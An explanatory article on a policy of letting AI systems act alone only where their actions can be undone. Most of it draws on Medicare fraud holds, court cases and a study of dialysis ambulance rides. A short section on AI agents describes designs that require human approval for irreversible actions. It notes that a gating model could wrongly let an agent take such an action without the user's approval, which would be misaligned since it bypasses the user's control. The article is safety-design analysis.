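# Limiting AI judgments to reversible actions: evidence from fraud review and AI agents

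## What it means to let an AI act only where its mistakes can be undone

Many AI systems make judgments that trigger further action. Depending on a model's score, a bank may stop a transfer, or a reviewer at an insurer may open a file on a bill. One way to make such systems safer is to improve their judgments. Another is to assume that some judgments will be wrong and limit what they can trigger. Under this second approach, an AI system may on its own trigger only consequences that people can delay or undo, such as a hold, which temporarily stops a payment while someone checks it, and people decide on everything else.

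Medicare, the US federal health programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, pays more than a billion claims a year to more than 1.4 million providers (the doctors, hospitals, clinics and companies that bill it). To see how the rule applies, suppose software flags one of those claims as suspicious. Medicare could hold the payment until a reviewer has read the patient's records, or it could refuse the claim. If it has already paid, it could demand the money back or refer the case to prosecutors.

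Suppose the software flags 1,000 bills and 100 of them are legitimate (false positives). If a flag means a hold, the providers get the money for those 100 bills late. If it means a denial, they have to collect records and appeal, and some will decide that a small bill isn't worth the trouble. If it means a demand for repayment, they may have spent the money on wages months ago. If it means a prosecution, people have to go to court, and dropping the charges later does not refund their legal fees or bring back the patients who left. One flag in ten is wrong in each case, but the harm differs enormously. How much it differs depends on the sums at stake and on how often the flag is right.

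All of these branches exist in practice. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has a Fraud Prevention System that gives providers risk scores based on their billing patterns. *Medicare* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that in fiscal year 2024 information from the system contributed to the leads behind 137 of 303 payment suspensions, 1,017 of 2,394 recoveries of overpaid money, and 115 of the 232 referrals that law enforcement accepted. CMS counts a case as linked even when the software contributed little, so these figures are better evidence of what a flag can lead to than of how much it mattered.

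In each of those cases, a person reviewed the flag before it had consequences. CMS officials told GAO that the agency has no authority to deny an individual claim based solely on data analytics. The models produce leads, which contractors' staff sort. Where the staff suspect fraud, they open an investigation, which can include visiting sites, interviewing patients and reading records. The CMS position is close to an official statement of the rule, although the agency's stated reason is a limit on its legal powers rather than reversibility.

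### The path of a claim

Most of the evidence on the rule comes from Medicare and from Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people with low incomes. MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes how claims are processed in traditional Medicare, where the programme pays providers directly for each service. After treating a patient, the provider has a year to send a claim to a Medicare administrative contractor, a private company that processes claims for one region. The contractor's software checks that the claim is complete and looks for duplicates. For practitioners' and outpatient claims, it then applies more than 4.5 million coding rules to catch services that shouldn't be billed together and quantities no patient could need, such as the trimming of 13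 toenails. A claim that complies with every policy and needs no further investigation is "clean", and the contractor must pay it within 30 days or owe the provider interest.

Software already refuses claims without human review by applying fixed rules to the information on the claim. None of those rules estimates how likely the provider is to be lying. The initial denial rate in 2024, counting every reason for refusal, was 8 percent for hospital and other institutional claims, 10 percent for doctors' and outpatient claims, and 14 percent for medical equipment. Providers and patients can appeal through five levels. People read the medical records for fewer than 1 percent of claims.

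The checks relevant to the rule happen at different points along this route, and a mistake affects something different at each point.

| Check | When it happens | What a wrong flag puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | Before the patient receives the service | The treatment, which may have to wait |
| Preclaim review | Before the provider sends the claim, though care may already have begun | Payment for care under way |
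| Prepayment review | After the claim arrives, before Medicare pays | The provider's cash while a reviewer reads the records |
| Payment suspension | While CMS investigates the provider | Part or all of the provider's Medicare income |
| Post-payment review | After Medicare has paid | Money the provider may have spent |

Medicaid works in much the same way but involves more parties. Each state runs its own programme, the federal government matches the state's spending, and a state may pay private health plans, which then pay the providers. States must build Medicare-style coding rules into their own systems, and the contractors who investigate suspicious Medicare billing also cover Medicaid.

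The traditional method, known as "pay and chase", is to review claims after paying them. Brandt (2026), in *Protecting Patients and Safeguarding Taxpayer Dollars*, testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of CMS, described a move to what the agency calls "caught and stopped" and reported $5.7 billion in suspended Medicare payments in 2025. CMS suspected fraud in those payments but had not necessarily proved it. Acting before payment matters because of schemes like those GAO describes, including "bust-out" schemes, in which a company suddenly submits a flood of false claims and collects before contractors notice, and organised groups that route the proceeds abroad. Paying such claims is irreversible, but a suspended payment can still be released or refused.

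### Fraud and improper payment

A flag on a payment cannot establish fraud. Fraud means obtaining something of value through wilful misrepresentation, and GAO adds that only a court or another adjudicator can determine whether an act was fraud. An improper payment is one that Medicare or Medicaid should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, under the programme's rules. Every fraudulent payment is improper, but most improper payments in Medicare come from missing documentation or other errors, according to MedPAC.

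The published totals are estimates of improper payments, a broader category than fraud. Medicare's total was $56.7 billion in fiscal 2025. Traditional Medicare accounted for $28.8 billion of that, and 68 percent of the traditional Medicare amount was due to insufficient or missing documentation. *Medicaid Program Integrity* (2026), from MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, gives a Medicaid total of $31.1 billion for 2024, with 74 percent due to missing documentation. A missing document may conceal a service the patient never needed or just a filing mistake. The reviewers who produce the Medicaid estimate do not collect enough information to tell which, and GAO reports that no reliable estimate of Medicare fraud exists.

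An odd billing pattern is a decent reason for software to trigger a request for medical records, but a poor reason to accuse someone of theft. MACPAC notes that "upcoding", billing a service at a higher level of complexity than the one delivered, can be fraud or mere abuse of the rules, depending on what the provider knew and intended, which a billing record doesn't show. A sudden jump in claims may be the start of a bust-out scheme or the result of seasonal illness, which is one reason the contractors ask health professionals to help design their models. Because investigators never examine most claims, nobody can say with much confidence how often such a model is right.

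### Delayable, reversible, compensable

People who call an action "safe to automate" often have one of three properties in mind without saying which.

A decision is delayable if waiting does little damage. In *AI-Enabled Fraud Is on the Rise*, Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's main value in fraud prevention lies in detecting uncertainty early and slowing risky transactions so that a person has time to think. This works for delayable decisions, such as a wire transfer, but works badly for a patient in an emergency room. Medicare's current trial of AI in prior authorization excludes emergency services and any others where a significant delay would put patients at substantial risk.

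An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state, including for the people affected, without much effort or expense. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring that state exactly after software acts. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever undoes the action must already have the power to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A log of what happened can meet the first condition without helping to meet the other two.

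A loss is compensable if someone can offset it without putting things back exactly as they were. For example, when Medicare pays a clean claim late, it owes the provider interest, which compensates for the delay but cannot undo it. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a compensable action can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

Whether an action can wait is separate from whether it can be undone. A prosecution can usually wait, but no one can fully take it back. A hacker's live session has to be cut off immediately, though the connection is easy to restore afterwards. A hold on a payment satisfies the rule only if the payment can be delayed and the hold can be reversed. A promise to compensate for the loss later is a weaker safeguard than either condition.

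An action may be easier to reverse for one party than for another. Foley's *Medicare Payment Suspensions Emerge as a Key Tool in Federal Anti-Fraud Efforts*, a law firm's guide, gives the legal definition of a payment suspension, in which a contractor withholds approved payments until it has determined the size of an overpayment, or until an investigation of a "credible allegation of fraud" is over. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proceeding for offset or recoupment* (2011), the withheld money then covers any overpayment and other debts to the government, and the provider ordinarily receives the rest. Financially, this is about as reversible as an action gets for the agency. But the provider still has to meet payroll while the money is withheld. Bloomberg Law's *Suspended Without a Net*, a guide for providers, describes a suspension as potentially fatal, with no effective legal remedy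 to block one.

A guide for providers has every reason to state the danger strongly, but a Texas case that involved no AI suggests the danger is real. In October 2016 a Medicare contractor audited 43 claims from a home health agency called Family Rehabilitation and concluded that it had overbilled on 93 percent of them, mainly because of faulty paperwork on patients' initial certification. Home Health & Hospice Week's *Court Grants Potential Overpay Breathing Room* reports that the contractor then extrapolated from this sample to demand $7.9 million. (Justia's summary of the appeal, *Family Rehabilitation, Inc. v. Azar* (2018), gives about $7.6 million.) Medicare began collecting by withholding the agency's current payments before the agency had a hearing with an administrative law judge. By June 2018, according to the court order quoted in AGG's *What's Past Is Prologue* (2018), the agency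 had laid off 39 employees, almost 89 percent of its staff, and was caring for eight patients, down from 289.

The federal appeals court had by then allowed the agency's suit to go ahead, partly because a later hearing could not repair the damage of going out of business. A trial court eventually barred the government from collecting until the hearing stage was complete, and Midpage's *Family Rehabilitation v. Becerra* (2021) records that this ruling was also appealed. The dispute was about recovering past payments, not holding new ones, but the agency lost its employees and patients because its cash stopped, as it would under a hold. If Family Rehabilitation had won every argument about its paperwork, Medicare could have returned the money but not the 39 employees or the 281 patients.

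### The same rule for AI agents

A fraud model only produces a score, which an investigator can review before anyone acts on it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, and each action it requests from a tool is a tool call. An agent asked to clear up a shared project may edit files, delete some of them, email colleagues and renew a subscription. No person reviews these actions before they take effect unless someone has added that step.

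That is why several recent designs borrow the rule. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a model spec, a document setting out how an AI model should behave. It tells the model to accept a somewhat worse expected result in exchange for a smaller chance of disaster, because irreversible errors, unlike bad but recoverable ones, leave no room for correction. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that write, defend and test software, ranks reversibility as the most important test of whether to automate an action because it "converts an error into a cost". It rightly scores the severity of the harm and the time available for review separately, since a reversible action can still do serious harm before it is undone.

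*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security team's agent that may isolate an email or cut off a live session on its own authority. It needs a person's explicit authorization to wipe data or destroy a credential, and it must supply a script for reversing every action it proposes. An employee who loses a session halfway through urgent work might dispute that the action is reversible, a smaller version of Family Rehabilitation's complaint.

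An AI agent may have permission to use a tool even if nobody can undo the result. Waghmare and Sufi point out that people who read a public message still remember it after it is deleted. Restoring an old copy of a file can also erase work a colleague did after the agent's edit. Sorting an agent's actions by how fully they can be undone takes considerable work.

The rule lets an AI take reversible actions without human approval. Medicare could not have a person approve each of its more than one billion claims a year, and constant approval requests are also a problem for AI agents. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats repeated requests for confirmation as a burden on the user, and separates permissions for reading, drafting and reversible changes from permissions for outside communication and irreversible commitments. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people work alongside web-browsing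 agents, applies the idea to each action. The agent can scroll freely but must always get approval to upload a file. Clicking a button could do anything, so a second language model judges whether to ask the user. This saves human attention, but if that model wrongly allows a click, an irreversible action can happen without the user's approval.

The rule lets an AI act by itself when the action can be undone, which is different from limiting it to advice. *Spectrum AI*, on the use of AI in government, describes a range from the text recognition that the US Postal Service has used since 1965, through tools that assist a decision, to systems that act alone. "Advice" covers much of that range and does not limit what a person may do with it. If a reviewer glances at a risk score and refers a doctor for prosecution, a human is in charge, but a model's error can still lead to something irreversible.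 Medicare's present arrangement is closer to advice, since the software generates a lead and people decide whether to suspend payment. Under the rule, the software could place a short hold by itself, and a reviewer would then extend it or release the payment.

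## Comparing the cost of a wrong hold with the cost of a wrong payment

Whether an automatic hold does more good than harm depends partly on what share of the held claims are bad. That share can be low even when the software is good, because bad claims are rare.

In an invented example, a payer receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 1 percent, or 10,000, are bad. Its filter catches 90 percent of the bad claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. That is 9,000 bad claims and 49,500 legitimate ones, so only about 15 percent of the 58,500 flagged claims are bad. The filter is still useful, since a flagged claim is about fifteen times as likely to be bad as one picked at random. But if the payer refused every flagged claim, about 85 percent of its refusals would be wrong.

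The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all claims that are bad. GAO's *Improper Payments* estimates improper payment rates for fiscal 2025 at 6.6 percent in traditional Medicare and 32.7 percent in the Earned Income Tax Credit, which is for low-paid workers. If those were the base rates, about 56 percent of the claims the same filter flagged would be bad in the first case and about 90 percent in the second. But GAO's rates measure dollars rather than claims, and they include payments with missing paperwork. A filter could therefore be right about most of the files it flags as incomplete but wrong about most of those it flags as fraudulent. The 5 percent false-positive rate is also invented, although measured rates exist for some real filters, including those the US tax agency uses to hold refunds.

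### When a hold is worth its cost

Suppose a claim has been flagged. The payer can either pay and chase or hold the claim for review. Let p be the chance that the claim is bad, V its value, and r the share of a wrong payment that the payer eventually recovers. Let c be the cost of a review and d the harm that the delay does to an honest claimant. The average costs are:

- Pay and chase: p × V × (1 − r)
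- Hold: c + (1 − p) × d

If p = 0.15, V = $1,000, r = 0.1 and c = $20, paying first loses an average of $135. Holding costs an average of $20 plus 0.85d, so it is cheaper when d is below ($135 − $20) / 0.85, which is also about $135, by coincidence. A large hospital that waits a month for $1,000 loses a few dollars of interest, far below that limit, but a family that misses its rent may lose much more than $135.

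The recovery share has a large effect, and Medicare reviews provide some evidence on it. HHS OIG's *Enhancements Needed in the Tracking and Collection of Medicare Overpayments*, by the inspector general of the US health department, examined overpayments that fraud contractors referred for collection in fiscal 2014. Medicare's payment contractors sought $482 million and collected 20 percent of it, compared with 7 percent in an earlier review. The fiscal 2014 rate was 11 percent for home health and hospice companies and 59 percent for Part A, which mainly covers hospital care. A later audit, HHS OIG's *CMS Reported Collecting Just Over Half of the $498 Million* (2022), examined overpayments that the inspector general's own audits had found. CMS reported collecting 55 percent of that money but could document less than half of the amount it reported.

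The Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments* (2024) explains that fraud losses are hard to collect because the recipient is unlikely to repay and the government usually has no future payments to deduct the debt from. A hospital that made a billing error will still be sending Medicare claims next year, so the government can deduct the debt from those payments. The case for holding a payment to a company that may vanish is therefore much stronger than the case for holding one to an established hospital, even if the two claims look equally suspicious.

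A payer can also raise r without holding payments. HHS OIG recommended that CMS require home health companies to have surety bonds, in which an outside firm guarantees part of a company's debt. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and said it was working out how to avoid an undue burden on providers.

The simple formula also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, that trying to recover a wrong payment costs nothing, and that holds don't change anyone's behaviour. Each of these assumptions affects the comparison, as does the size of the claim.

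| Change to the invented example | A hold is cheaper while d is below |
|---|---|
| None | $135 |
| The payer recovers 20 percent of wrong payments | $118 |
| The payer recovers 59 percent of wrong payments | $49 |
| The claim is worth $200 | $8 |
| Reviewers miss a fifth of the bad claims | $104 |
| Reviewers also refuse 5 percent of the honest claims for good | $54 |
| The payer spends $20 on a review whether it pays first or not | $159 |
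| Holds deter half of all bad claims | $60 |

Reviewers' wrong refusals weaken the case for reviewing claims before payment more than missed fraud does, because most of the claims under review are honest. The cost of recovering money after payment, an approach known as "pay and chase", strengthens that case. A payer must identify the bad claims before it can recover any money, so someone has to review the claims either way, and collection letters and lawsuits cost extra. Leaving out these costs makes pay and chase look cheaper than it is.

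If holds deter half of the bad claims, only about 8 percent of flagged claims are bad, so each hold looks harder to justify. But the payer also receives 5,000 fewer bad claims, worth $5 million. An analyst who looked only at the held claims would miss this benefit and conclude that the policy was failing. Holds can also drive away honest providers, and the threat of a later lawsuit can deter fraud without any hold, which is why economists compare regulation with lawsuits as whole systems.

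### Delay grows with the queue

The harm d grows as the wait gets longer. If delay costs an honest claimant $4 per working day, a hold in the original example stops being worthwhile after about 34 working days.

If the 58,500 flags are spread over a year of 250 working days, 234 claims are flagged each day. If the reviewers can finish only 200 a day, the backlog grows by 34 claims a day. After 200 working days it reaches 6,800 claims, and a newly flagged claim waits 34 days for review. From then on, each new hold costs more than it saves, even though the filter and the reviewers are as accurate as before.

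A slightly more accurate filter would prevent this. If it wrongly flagged 4 percent of legitimate claims instead of 5, and still caught as many bad ones, it would produce about 194 flags a day, which the reviewers could handle. But a filter that flags fewer legitimate claims usually misses more bad ones too. That may be acceptable, since software can produce extra flags at almost no cost and extra reviewers are expensive.

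The harm can also rise suddenly. A clinic may get through three weeks without a payment and then miss its payroll in the fourth. Many holds on one provider are worse than the same number spread over many providers, because a business that can absorb one late payment may not survive fifty. Family Rehabilitation, the Texas home health agency, lost most of its staff because its income stopped, which nobody could have predicted by calculating the harm from holding a single claim.

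### What the payer learns by waiting

The idea behind a hold is older than fraud software. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and an article by Claude Henry from the same year showed that waiting has a value of its own when a choice is irreversible and its results are uncertain. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value.

The standard example is a forest that someone could clear for farming now or later. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives figures for this example. Keeping the forest yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves ordinary, while clearing it later yields 140 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing now to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out and then choosing is worth 230, the average of 320 and 140.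 Clearing the forest today is therefore the best choice only if it yields more than 230, rather than more than 190.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the general version as a difference between two averages. If A and B are the later payoffs of the two choices, and E means the average over everything one might learn, the option value is

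E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

The left-hand term is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, and the right-hand term is the result of making the choice that looks best in advance. The left-hand term is always at least as large as the right-hand term, and the difference doesn't depend on risk aversion. But Fisher points out that the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision maker learns by waiting.

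If the payer has to decide on a flagged claim immediately, its best choice is to pay, at an average loss of $135. Refusing would cost honest claimants an average of $850. A free, instant review would remove the $135 loss, so the information is worth that much. The payer should wait if the review and the delay together cost less than $135. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, similarly found that a business should commit to an investment only when waiting costs more than the expected value of the new information. If the payer could always recover its money in full and for free, it would gain nothing by waiting, because it could pay now and correct the mistake later.

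The Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments* (2026) gives some indication of how often waiting would bring information, because it breaks down the reported causes of federal improper payments in fiscal 2025. For 66 percent of the total by value, the agency could have obtained the information it needed before paying but failed to use it, as when it pays a dead person without checking the government's death records. For another 8 percent, the information existed but the agency could not get it. For 15 percent, no known source had the information.

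These figures support checking before payment more strongly than they support long holds. Looking someone up in the death records takes very little time. Where no database has the answer, a hold helps only if the claimant can supply the missing evidence. The Earned Income Tax Credit shows why a high p alone does not make a program ideal for holds. Its rate of improper payments is very high, so a flag is likely to be right, but according to the Congressional Research Service the most common cause of those payments is that the data do not exist. The people waiting for the money also have low incomes.

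Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD chapter discusses the argument that governments should postpone climate policy until the science improves. Governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but warming during the delay may also be permanent, so the analysis has to include both. Similarly, a payment hold keeps the payer's options open, but the claimant may go out of business while waiting.

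Option value is also easy to overrate. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary values correctly. For payments, this suggests measuring r and d before relying on a general preference for waiting.

### Two court decisions on waiting for money

American courts have had to make much the same comparison in cases that didn't involve AI. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether New York could stop a person's welfare payments before holding a hearing. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility discussed it with them and then asked a supervisor to agree. The recipient had seven days to request a review by a higher official and could send a written statement. If that official agreed with the caseworker, the payments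 stopped at once. The recipient could have a full hearing afterwards, and anyone who won it received all the money wrongly withheld.

On paper, the city could reverse the cut-off completely, but the U.S. Supreme Court still required a hearing before the cut-off because stopping the money could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits." It added that people who have to spend their days looking for food and shelter are less able to contest the decision. The wait therefore made mistakes harder to correct as well as more painful. Mistakes were already a considerable risk because these cases often depended on disputed facts and on whom to believe, and many recipients could not write an effective statement.

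The majority accepted that New York would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people before their hearings. In the formula, r was close to zero, which makes the case for stopping payment as strong as possible, but the majority decided that d outweighed that case. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying even deliberate frauds until it held a hearing.

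Six years later the Court reached the opposite result in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency, relying on reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, decided that he was no longer disabled, and his benefits ended. He argued that he was entitled to a hearing first.

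The justices weighed three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the government's interest, including cost. The first corresponds roughly to d, the second to 1 − p and the accuracy of the review, and the third to c and the money lost. The majority reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on being poor, so a worker who lost them might have savings, family income or other public aid. Anyone who won later would receive full back payment. The majority admitted that the process took more than a year and that the hardship "may be significant", but thought it would probably be less than in *Goldberg*.

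In assessing the risk of error, the majority trusted written medical reports more than the contested testimony in welfare cases, but claimants won 58.6 percent of the appeals they brought after the agency had reconsidered their cases. The reversal rate was 12.2 percent of all denials, or 3.3 percent excluding mistakes corrected at reconsideration. None of these figures is the true error rate. Claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the decision was originally wrong, and some people with good cases presumably never appealed. Appeals are an imperfect measure of a fraud filter's errors for the same reasons.

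The majority also noted that the government would recover little of what it paid to ineligible people while they waited, and that deserving claimants might eventually bear this cost because programme budgets are limited. This concern is fair and applies to every rule that favours paying first.

*Mathews* is less convincing on need. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that after the benefits stopped, a lender foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and creditors repossessed their furniture, leaving Eldridge, his wife and their children to sleep in one bed. Back payment could compensate for that but not reverse it. The majority said that procedural rules should fit typical cases rather than the exceptions. A hold policy designed around the average d will have the same weakness unless it provides separately for people who cannot wait.

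### Who pays for the delay

A court can weigh the claimant's hardship. An agency or insurer has much less reason to, because it pays for the review and loses the money on a bad claim, while the claimant bears the harm of the delay, d. If it ignores d and recovers 10 percent of wrong payments, it will hold a $1,000 claim whenever the chance that the claim is bad exceeds about 2 percent, since the expected loss is then more than the $20 review. If the delay costs an honest claimant $100, the right cut-off is 12 percent. Holding claims between those two cut-offs saves the payer money on average, but the harm to honest claimants is greater than the savings.

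Overuse is only a tendency, because other pressures can counter it. Providers complain, politicians hear about unpaid hospitals, and officials don't lose their own money when fraud gets through. The waits in the two court cases are consistent with that tendency. New York's rules called for a hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within 12 more, but counsel conceded before the U.S. Supreme Court that nobody kept to those limits. In *Mathews*, the claimant went without benefits throughout the year-long process, while the agency lost nothing by being slow.

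A deadline works better when missing it has a consequence. The simplest is that the payer must release the money when time runs out unless a reviewer has found a specific reason to extend the hold. This limits d directly and forces the payer to flag only as many claims as its reviewers can handle. But a fraudster may be paid because the reviewers were busy, and reviewers under pressure may refuse claims to clear their backlog. A payer could limit its losses from fraud by releasing only part of a large claim or requiring a bond first.

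Interest on late payments makes the payer bear some of the cost, but at ordinary rates it is too small to have much effect. At 5 percent a year, a $1,000 claim held for 34 working days earns less than $7 in interest, while the delay causes $136 of harm at $4 per working day. Medicare pays interest on late payments only for clean claims, which excludes claims under review. If the interest comes from the benefit fund, the office that chose to hold the claim may hardly notice it.

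The payer could also be required to cover the claimant's legal fees whenever it loses an appeal. Claimants could then afford to contest a wrong refusal over a small sum, and the payer would have a reason to drop weak cases early. But this would help only people who appeal, and New York itself argued in *Goldberg* that most people whose benefits it stopped never challenged the decision. A deadline is more useful for them because it releases the money without their having to ask.

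## Approval before payment: dialysis ambulance rides and denied doctors' bills

Unlike a hold, prior authorization happens before the work is done, when the provider can still decline to do it and the payer has nothing to recover. The most thorough comparison of prior authorization with pay and chase covers ambulance rides to dialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed.

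Dialysis patients usually go to a clinic three times a week, and many travel by car or public transport. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient has no other safe way to get there, but for years it paid the bills first and seldom asked for proof. The rides were lucrative because ambulance companies collected a base fee plus mileage, often for passengers who needed no medical attention on the way. The base fee has since reached about $272, plus $8.76 a mile.

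*Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) counted 37.5 million dialysis ambulance rides between 2003 and 2017, which cost Medicare $7.7 billion. The number of rides more than tripled from 2003 to 2014, while the number of patients with kidney failure grew by 54 percent. Prosecutors alleged that some companies paid patients to ride, gave them bonuses for recruiting others, and falsified records.

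The government first responded with lawsuits. Over about 25 years it brought 43 criminal cases, which can end in prison, and the researchers also found 26 civil cases, which can end in penalties of up to three times the money taken. In December 2014 Medicare began to require prior authorization in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina, where these rides were especially common. It extended the rule to Delaware, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia, West Virginia and the District of Columbia in January 2016, and finished extending it nationwide in August 2022. Under the rule, a company has to send in documents showing that a patient needs an ambulance and renew the approval periodically.

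### Comparing the rule with lawsuits

The staggered start let the economists separate the effect of the rule from everything else that was changing. They took the 94 federal court districts and added up each district's payments for dialysis rides month by month. They then lined up the months around the date when the rule took effect locally, covering two years on either side, and measured each month against the last one before the rule. Finally, they removed permanent differences between districts, since some always have more rides than others, and nationwide changes, which also show up in districts without the rule. In simplified form, the equation is

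log(payments + 1) = district effect + month effect + effect of the rule + error.

In an invented example, monthly payments fall from $100,000 to $35,000 in a district with the rule and rise from $100,000 to $105,000 in a district without it. The first district would have been expected to reach $105,000 too without the rule, so the estimated effect is a 67 percent fall, from $105,000 to $35,000.

This reasoning fails if the two kinds of district would have followed different trends even without the rule. That can't be observed directly, but three checks support the reasoning. The second group of states came under the rule a year later and saw almost as large a fall as the first. Emergency rides, which needed no approval, did not change. The result also held when the economists compared districts under the rule only with those bordering them.

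They applied the same method to lawsuits, using the date of a district's first criminal or civil case instead of the rule's start date.

| Average change over the following two years | Prior authorization | First criminal case | First civil case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare payments for the rides | −68% | −19% | −4% |
| Number of rides | −60% | −24% | +3% |
| Companies providing them | −25% | −4% | +1% |

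None of the changes after civil cases is distinguishable from zero, nor is the change in the number of companies after criminal cases. The 19 percent fall in payments is only weakly significant. The paper's introduction and conclusion report a 68 percent fall in rides, but its estimates show that 68 percent is the fall in payments and imply that rides fell by about 60 percent.

Lawsuits were possible everywhere throughout the period, so the study measures the added effect of an actual case when the threat of one already exists. It doesn't show what would happen if prosecutors stopped bringing cases. Medicare also introduced prior authorization while that threat was in place, so the rule might work less well without the threat. The economists did look for an effect of the threat itself, using the hours that government lawyers spent in court in each district, and found no clear relationship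 with rides or payments.

After criminal cases, Medicare payments to the accused companies fell nearly to zero. Civil cases had no visible effect, even on the companies that the government or whistleblowers sued. About 85 percent of the drop in spending after a criminal case came from other companies in the same district, which suggests that the case deterred them. Audits can also have a deterrent effect.

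### What happened to the patients and the companies

A fall in payments is a real saving only if patients didn't need the rides that stopped. Eliason and colleagues tested this using about 15 million monthly patient records. In the year after the rule began, there was no detectable change in how many dialysis sessions patients attended, how often they went into hospital for any reason, how often they went in with excess fluid (a sign of too little dialysis), or how many died. Patients attended about 12 sessions a month, and the data rule out a drop of even 0.6 percent. The results were similar for patients who had taken at least 100 ambulance rides before the rule.

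The evidence on deaths is less precise. About 1 percent of the patients died in a given month, and the study's margin of error includes a relative increase of roughly 15 percent. But a large increase seems unlikely, because dialysis attendance hardly changed and missing dialysis is the most obvious way losing a ride could kill someone.

The patients who still rode were sicker than earlier riders, as expected if the rule was screening out people who could travel some other way. The median rider used ambulances in six different months during the two years before the rule and in three during the two years after it.

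Some hardship would not appear in any of these measures. Under Medicare's manual, an ambulance ride does not qualify for payment if the patient could safely travel another way, even when no other transport is available. A patient without a car might have had to ask a relative for a lift three times a week, and the refusal would still count as correct, with no effect on health.

The fall in the number of companies is harder to interpret. Among those that left as soon as the rule began, the share of claims that Medicare refused rose from 8.1 to 52.5 percent, which suggests that many had been billing for patients who didn't qualify. But more than half of the companies for which dialysis rides were a small sideline also stopped offering them. Some of these were presumably honest companies that decided the rides weren't worth the extra paperwork.

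Reviewers approved 35 percent of requests in the first year and between 57 and 66 percent in later years. The economists read the pattern of refusals as evidence that companies stopped submitting requests for patients who would be refused. Companies could also have become better at filling in the forms. An official evaluation that the paper cites favours the first explanation, because it found that reviewers typically refused requests when patients did not meet the medical requirements.

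The paper estimates that if Medicare had required prior authorization from 2003, it would have saved $4.8 billion and paid for 21.2 million fewer rides. Running the programme nationally would have cost about $28 million a year. The savings estimate applies results from eight states and the District of Columbia to the whole country and to earlier years, when fraud may have been less common or less organised. In the places that had the rule, Medicare saved more than $300 million in the first two years. Even under extreme assumptions about paperwork costs, companies' extra expenses were about 8 percent of Medicare's savings.

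### Why penalties after the fact were too weak

An influential economic theory would have predicted the opposite. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treats a potential offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. An offender who cares only about the average penalty will respond the same way to a 10 percent chance of a $10,000 fine and a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 fine. The second policy is cheaper because the government has to catch far fewer people. Becker noted limits to this argument, including that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very harsh.

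Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, adds that courts need to examine behaviour only when something has gone wrong. In his example, a $2,000 sprinkler system cuts a restaurant's risk of a fire from 4 to 1 percent, and a fire does $100,000 of damage. Inspecting every restaurant costs $500 per restaurant. If a restaurant without sprinklers must pay for any fire, its expected bill is $4,000, so it installs them without an inspection. A court then has to investigate only the 1 percent of restaurants that still have fires, which costs an average of $5 across all restaurants.

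The example assumes that the restaurant can pay. If its owner could lose at most $40,000, the expected bill would be 4 percent of that, or $1,600, and going without sprinklers would be cheaper. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations in choosing between lawsuits and advance rules: who knows more about the risk, whether offenders can pay for the harm, whether they are likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run. The ambulance results fit Shavell's theory reasonably well, since offenders often couldn't pay and were unlikely to be sued.

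Fraud was hard to detect, partly because the bill for an unnecessary ambulance ride looks like any other and a patient who is receiving kickbacks has no reason to complain. Eliason and colleagues estimate that about 1,150 companies may have provided fraudulent rides between 2007 and 2014. Of these, 28 (2.4 percent) faced criminal cases and 44 (3.8 percent) faced civil ones.

Government lawyers also gave the economists recovery figures for 27 of the cases. The average recovery was just under $1.2 million, about half of what the defendants owed. Ten had paid in full, while 11 had paid less than a fifth.

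The paper combines these figures in a simple model. A company commits fraud if

G > P(criminal) × F(criminal) + P(civil) × F(civil),

where G is the profit from fraud, each P is the chance of facing that kind of case, and each F is the penalty. The money part of a penalty cannot exceed the company's assets, which an owner can spend before the case begins. Multiplying the chance of a case by the average recovery gives an expected cost of about $72,000. The companies that ended up in court had each received about $5.4 million from Medicare. Leaving prison aside, fraud paid as long as it had a profit margin above 1.4 percent.

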